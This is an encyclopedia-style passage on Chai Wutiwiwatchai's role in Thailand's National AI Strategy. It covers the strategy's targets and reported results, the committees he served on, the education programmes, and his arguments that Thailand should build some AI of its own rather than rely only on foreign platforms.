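NECTEC marked its fortieth anniversary at its annual conference and exhibition in September 2026. In the press release *เนคเทค สวทช. ฉายภาพเทคโนโลยีอนาคต ชวนสำรวจความเป็นไปได้ของ Quantum* (2026), Chai named three fields Thailand should prepare for: quantum technology, communication through space and physical AI. Bangkokbiznews' *เนคเทค ฉายภาพเทคโนโลยีอนาคต Quantum* (2026) carried almost the same text, so it adds little independent evidence.

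In quantum technology, NECTEC would concentrate on post-quantum cryptography and some kinds of quantum sensing. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break some current methods. It runs on ordinary computers, so Thailand could adopt it without building a quantum computer. Quantum sensors use quantum effects to make very precise measurements, and would extend the centre's older interest in sensors.

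Chai argued for space communication mainly because he wanted Thailand to prepare its technical standards early, as it had for computers and internet-connected devices. He expected satellites in low Earth orbit to become part of everyday communication.

Physical AI refers to robots and other automated machines that sense their surroundings, learn from them and respond. Chai expected it to change manufacturing and services.

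The plans overlapped only partly with those of the ministry above NSTDA. At the same event, its permanent secretary, Supachai Pathumnakul, named four priorities: light-based semiconductors, quantum technology, the health economy and the space economy. He did not include physical AI, which was on Chai's list. Chai described his three fields as subjects that NECTEC had begun to study. His term as director was due to end in less than a month, so most decisions about funding and research in those fields would fall to the next director.

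## Part in Thai AI policy and public statements on AI

Much of NECTEC's AI work was part of the government's National AI Strategy and Action Plan for 2022 to 2027 (the National AI Strategy). The higher education and science ministry, to which NSTDA is attached, shares the strategy with the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. Chai held posts on committees that steered the strategy, and he explained it in public from 2022.

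### Origins and design of the National AI Strategy

Chai described the strategy's origins in an August 2022 article for the OECD's AI website, *Thailand’s AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*. He wrote that Thailand had been following its place in the consultancy Oxford Insights' ranking of how ready governments are for AI. Thailand at first did well compared with most of Southeast Asia, but then slipped. It had scored zero for vision because it had no formal national strategy.

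He dated the slip to 2021, but his later slides, *AI for Education And Lifelong Learning* (Wutiwiwatchai, 2025), list Thailand as 56th in 2019, 60th in 2020 and 59th in 2021, which puts the fall in 2020. A team was also already working on the strategy throughout 2020, holding workshops with government agencies and meeting companies, so the ranking was probably not the only motive. A working committee took over the draft in February 2021, and the prime minister's Cabinet Office approved the strategy on 26 July 2022.

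The plan's January 2022 text, which NSTDA's parent ministry and the digital ministry presented jointly, has five parts: ethics and law, infrastructure, education and skills, research, and the use of AI in government and business. Its goal for 2027 is an effective system for developing and applying AI that improves the economy and people's lives. Chai's 2023 prediction to The Nation therefore restated this official goal.

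The strategy covers ten sectors in two phases. In his 2022 article, Chai assigned government services, food and agriculture, and health care to 2022–2023, and the other seven sectors to 2024–2027. Two years later, he said in the Bangkok Post's *Thailand urged to upgrade status to AI application creator* that the first phase had covered only two sectors and the second would cover eight. The article does not explain the change.

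### The National AI Committee and Chai's posts

A National AI Committee oversees the plan, sets policy and considers measures to support it. A secretary's office handles the work of the committee and its subcommittees. Asia Society lists four subcommittees, responsible for regulation and society, data and infrastructure, people and research, and industry promotion and investment.

Changes of government interrupted this arrangement. In 2024 Chai said the second phase was waiting for the prime minister to appoint a new committee. To avoid further delay, the two ministries would pay for the work from their own budgets. The government approved a committee in April 2025, chaired by Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra with the digital minister as vice-chairman, according to *Thailand establishes National AI Committee to boost competitiveness* (2025). Later that year a new prime minister, Anutin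 Charnvirakul, appointed another. The Bangkok Post's *Call for plan to protect Thai workers from AI* (2026) reported that this committee was likely to become permanent, unlike earlier ones.

Chai's OECD profile, *Chai Wutiwiwatchai*, says only that he has played an important part in driving the strategy since 2022, but newspapers name two posts. In mid-2023 he spoke in the Bangkok Post's *Panel set to request B1bn AI budget* as deputy chairman of the National AI Policy and Action Plan Steering Committee. By June 2026 he was assistant secretary of the National AI Committee.

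His share in writing the strategy is unclear. In the 2022 article he used "we" throughout and did not separate his work from that of the officials around him. His later post was on the administrative side of the committee, but it is unclear whether he could also vote on its decisions or whether he kept the post after his term at NECTEC.

NECTEC built AI for Thai, an online collection of ready-made AI services that opened in 2019. Wutiwiwatchai reported that by 2024 the collection had 65 services and 13,000 accounts and had handled 49 million transactions. The digital ministry was due to take it over as a national platform. NECTEC also worked on AI courses with the Education Ministry and planned a centre for testing AI applications.

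In 2024 Chai expected NECTEC to receive 1 billion baht to train 30,000 people in AI by 2027, according to a newspaper article. The article also describes the sum as a combined public and private investment, so it is unclear how much of it NECTEC could spend.

### Targets and results

The plan has nine targets. The table compares them with the progress that Chai's slides and later reports give.

| Target for 2027 | Reported progress |
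|---|---|
| 600,000 people aware of the social and ethical side of AI | No total |
| One AI law or regulation in force | Form of regulation still undecided |
| 50th or better in the government readiness ranking | 31st in 2022, 37th in 2023, 34th in the 2025 edition |
| Investment in digital infrastructure for AI up 10% a year | No yearly figures |
| 30,000 more people in AI work | Apparently 7,500 trained, in groups with a combined goal of 24,000 |
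| 100 prototypes from research | No total |
| 48 billion baht of impact on business and society | No estimate |
| 600 more organisations using AI | 17.8% of 580 organisations surveyed in 2024 |
| Greater national competitiveness in AI | No agreed measure |

Thailand met the ranking target in 2022, but this is weak evidence of better technology. The overall score is the average of three parts:

Overall = (Government + Technology sector + Data and infrastructure) / 3

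Thailand's overall score rose from 52.6 in 2021 to 64.6 in 2022. The government score rose from 45.5 to 76.8, which accounts for 10.4 of the 12 points. Thailand had previously scored zero for vision, so much of the gain probably came from simply having a strategy. The technology sector score fell from 41.2 to 38.7, and Chai's slides identified technology as the weakest part. The overall score changed little after 2022. It was 63.0 in 2023 and, according to Post Today, 63.22 in 2025, although scores from different editions may not be fully comparable.

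The evidence on adoption is also limited. NSTDA and the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) sent questionnaires to 3,529 businesses in 2023, and 565 replied. Of these, 15.2% already used AI. The figure for 2024 was 17.8%, a rise that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The share that saw no need for AI or had no plans to use it changed much more, falling from 28.2% to 8.9%. Businesses interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply. The survey measured a percentage of respondents, so it cannot show whether 600 more organisations had adopted AI.

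Measured progress on AI skills depends on who counts as part of the AI workforce. Chai's slides divide people into researchers, engineers, "innovators" who use existing tools, and people with basic AI literacy. The slides give figures of "1,500 of 4,000" and "6,000 of 20,000" without fully explaining them. If these are people trained so far, the programme had reached less than a third of its combined goal for those groups. Engineers were especially scarce. In 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand was training about 200 a year, while the market needed 30,000.

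The legal target gradually dropped out of Chai's accounts of the plan. The January 2022 text called for one law or regulation. In his article that August, he wrote that Thailand would study how necessary AI laws were, and his later slides gave only the awareness target for this part of the strategy. In a roundtable report on Thailand, the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) still treated the choice between a dedicated AI law and rules for each sector as undecided.

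The clearest results are in computing. Installation of the LANTA supercomputer finished in 2022. In 2023, LANTA supported ten early projects, including a Thai language model, genomics research and air pollution forecasts. It opened to paying users in 2024 at 15–60% of the market price.

### The draft plan for 2027 to 2032

The next plan was still a draft in November 2026. Its vision is an "Intelligent Nation", and its four pillars are infrastructure, trust, people and the economy. Marut Buranarach outlined it in the talk that Post Today reported and also gave three broad aims for Thai AI. The first was sovereignty, meaning AI that understands Thai and reduces dependence on other countries. The second was trust, based on systems that people can inspect, and the third was economic and social value in fields where Thailand is already strong.

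The draft plan starts in 2027, the last year of the current plan. Post Today reports no numerical targets for it, so it is hard to tell whether it would correct the current plan's main weakness, that several of its goals have no published results. Marut advised government agencies to begin with a real problem and show results within 90 days. Chai's part in the draft is unknown.

### Committees, ethics guidelines and international bodies

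According to his OECD profile, Chai served on committees of three other public bodies. The profile gives no dates or titles, so it is unclear whether he sat on their main boards or on smaller advisory panels.

| Body | What it does | Chai's dates and title |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Supports electronic transactions and issues guidance on AI governance | Not given |
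| Digital Government Development Agency | Develops digital systems and services for government | Not given |
| Broadcasting and Telecommunications Research and Development Fund for Public Interest | Funds projects in broadcasting and telecommunications | Not given |

NECTEC joined ETDA and the Department of Medical Services in a consortium for sharing health data. In 2026 it was also expected to work with the Digital Government Development Agency on AI tools to help officials write and check the terms of reference for state AI projects.

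Chai's role in ethics guidelines is less certain. The advisers for NSTDA's AI ethics guideline include former NSTDA president Thaweesak Koanantakool and the Chulalongkorn University philosopher Soraj Hongladarom. NSTDA applied the guideline to its staff, research partners, subcontractors and firms in its science park, so it also covers NECTEC. Chai's profile mentions no work on it. ETDA's adviser Sak Segkhoonthod, not Chai, announced the separate governance guidelines that ETDA was preparing in 2023.

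There is no evidence that Chai drafted AI legislation or belonged to an international AI body. He contributed his OECD article to a website that states that such articles do not necessarily reflect the OECD's views. By contrast, the OECD profile *Kalaya Udomvitid* lists her as a member of the OECD's expert group on an AI index while she was a deputy executive director of NECTEC.

### The argument for skills

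In his OECD article, Chai named human capacity and skills as one of Thailand's main challenges. The country had some AI experts, but they had little formal contact with one another. Few businesses used AI because expertise was low, and existing research was not ready for sale. He blamed this partly on a lack of government support. His remedies were a national network of experts, university programmes, scholarships and cooperation with researchers abroad.

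The emphasis on education fits his earlier work on ThaiMOOC. In later slides he extended this emphasis to schools, with a plan to train 750 teachers and reach 45,000 pupils in 2025. A separate trial of lessons through chat software covered four courses, 35 schools and about 9,000 participants. The slides also describe a system that tracks how pupils read and watch lessons, finds gaps in their knowledge, and produces new material and quizzes to fill them. The slides include no results on how much the pupils learned.

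In May 2026, The Nation reported that the higher education minister, Yotchanan Wongsawat, had promised AI literacy for 20 million people within four years, in partnership with Google and the Thai company True. This was more than 30 times the plan's awareness target, though the two goals may not measure the same thing. The partnership also meant relying on a foreign company, Google, to teach skills that were supposed to make Thailand more independent.

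### From local services to AI sovereignty

By early 2019, while he was still a research unit director, Chai had advised Thai firms to build services on local data and not to compete with global companies' products. He seemed to ask for more in February 2026, when he argued that relying only on foreign platforms was a risk and that Thailand needed to help build technology itself, according to The Nation's *Thailand must shift from ‘technology user’ to ‘co-creator’ to survive, says NECTEC* (2026). "Co-creator" is the newspaper's summary of his position, but he did say that technology had become a matter of "national security and survival".

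Chai had made the security argument before 2026. In his 2023 interview with The Nation, he called such reliance "extremely dangerous" for economic stability and national security. In 2024 he wanted Thailand to become a creator of AI applications. He said the country had missed its chance in e-commerce and social media but could still benefit from AI because it had a supercomputer, data centres, engineers and start-ups.

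These positions are mostly compatible, because a firm that avoids competing with a global product can still create something new for Thai users. Several of Chai's examples from 2026 were of this kind, including HandySense B-Farm, an open smart-farming system that farmers can design themselves, and software for managing electric-vehicle charging stations. Later that year, Marut similarly said that Thailand did not need to compete in every area of AI.

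Chai's reason for building technology changed, as did his view of who should build it. He first advised firms on where they could compete, and later argued about what the country could safely leave to others. The later argument goes further because it can justify a state-funded language model even if a foreign one is better or cheaper. Chai has not discussed this difference himself.

Sak Segkhoonthod of ETDA shared the concern. He also called on Thailand to build its own capabilities and not rely solely on foreign technology, according to Leesa-nguansuk (2025) in *Thailand on course to become regional AI hub*. But the official strategy at the same event, Bangkok AI Week 2025, was more cautious. *Thailand unveils “Smart User” AI strategy, eyeing 500 billion baht investment* (The Reporter Asia, 2025) describes a plan to concentrate on applying AI rather than competing to build foundation models,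 the large general models on which developers base other products.

This "Smart User" approach points to the main objection to state-built AI. Foreign companies can spend far more on their models and improve them faster, so a Thai model may be out of date by the time government agencies adopt it. The same money could instead pay for training or for access to better systems. In 2024 the ThaiGPT language model project, in which NECTEC was a partner, was still waiting for its budget of 100 million baht. The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026) reported on TH-AI Passport, a scheme to give five million citizens access to professional-grade AI for 1,621 million baht. That is about 16 times the ThaiGPT budget, or 324 baht a person. Buying access has critics too, as the scheme was controversial before anyone had used it.

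Chai answers this kind of objection by saying that NECTEC works in areas the private sector has not yet reached. He pointed to ThaiSARN, the academic network that NECTEC pioneered before piloting the country's first commercial internet services. The example shows that a state centre can do early work that private companies later build on. But Thailand adopted internet technology that others had invented, so the example supports using foreign technology skilfully as much as building a Thai alternative.

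He has not explained how a state-built model would keep up with foreign ones. Building a Thai model also would not remove all dependence on outside developers. OpenThaiGPT, a flagship project of the strategy according to Chai's slides, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the OECD entry *National AI Service Platform*, OpenThaiGPT was built on existing open-source models. A country with its own copy of such a model can keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws, but may still need outside developers to improve it further. The security argument is therefore stronger for control over data and essential services than for building every part of the technology in Thailand.

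### Statements on ethics, safety and risk

Chai has mostly discussed AI ethics in terms of standards, testing and education. In his OECD article, he wrote that Thailand would base its ethics policies partly on the OECD AI Principles and teach the public about them. In 2024 he said NECTEC's planned testing centre would help ensure standards and governance for AI applications. In 2026 he said the centre was preparing laboratories and standards to build trust in AI. He did not say which risks the laboratories would test for or what would happen to a system that failed.

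Chai's slides *AI Thailand* (Wutiwiwatchai, 2022) reproduce a chart by the research firm Gartner that puts both AI governance and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, at the earliest stage of public interest. The chart is Gartner's assessment and does not show whether Chai considered AGI likely or dangerous.

His articles, interviews and slides do not discuss loss of human control over AI or the deliberate misuse of AI, such as for fraud or cyberattacks. The slides mention fraud detection and cybersecurity only as uses for AI. The national plan lists preventing misuse as an aim, but that is the two ministries' wording, and his own views on both subjects are unknown.

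In June 2026 NECTEC urged the National AI Committee to make job losses caused by AI a priority. Until then, Chai's main public argument for training had been that Thailand had too few people able to build and use AI.
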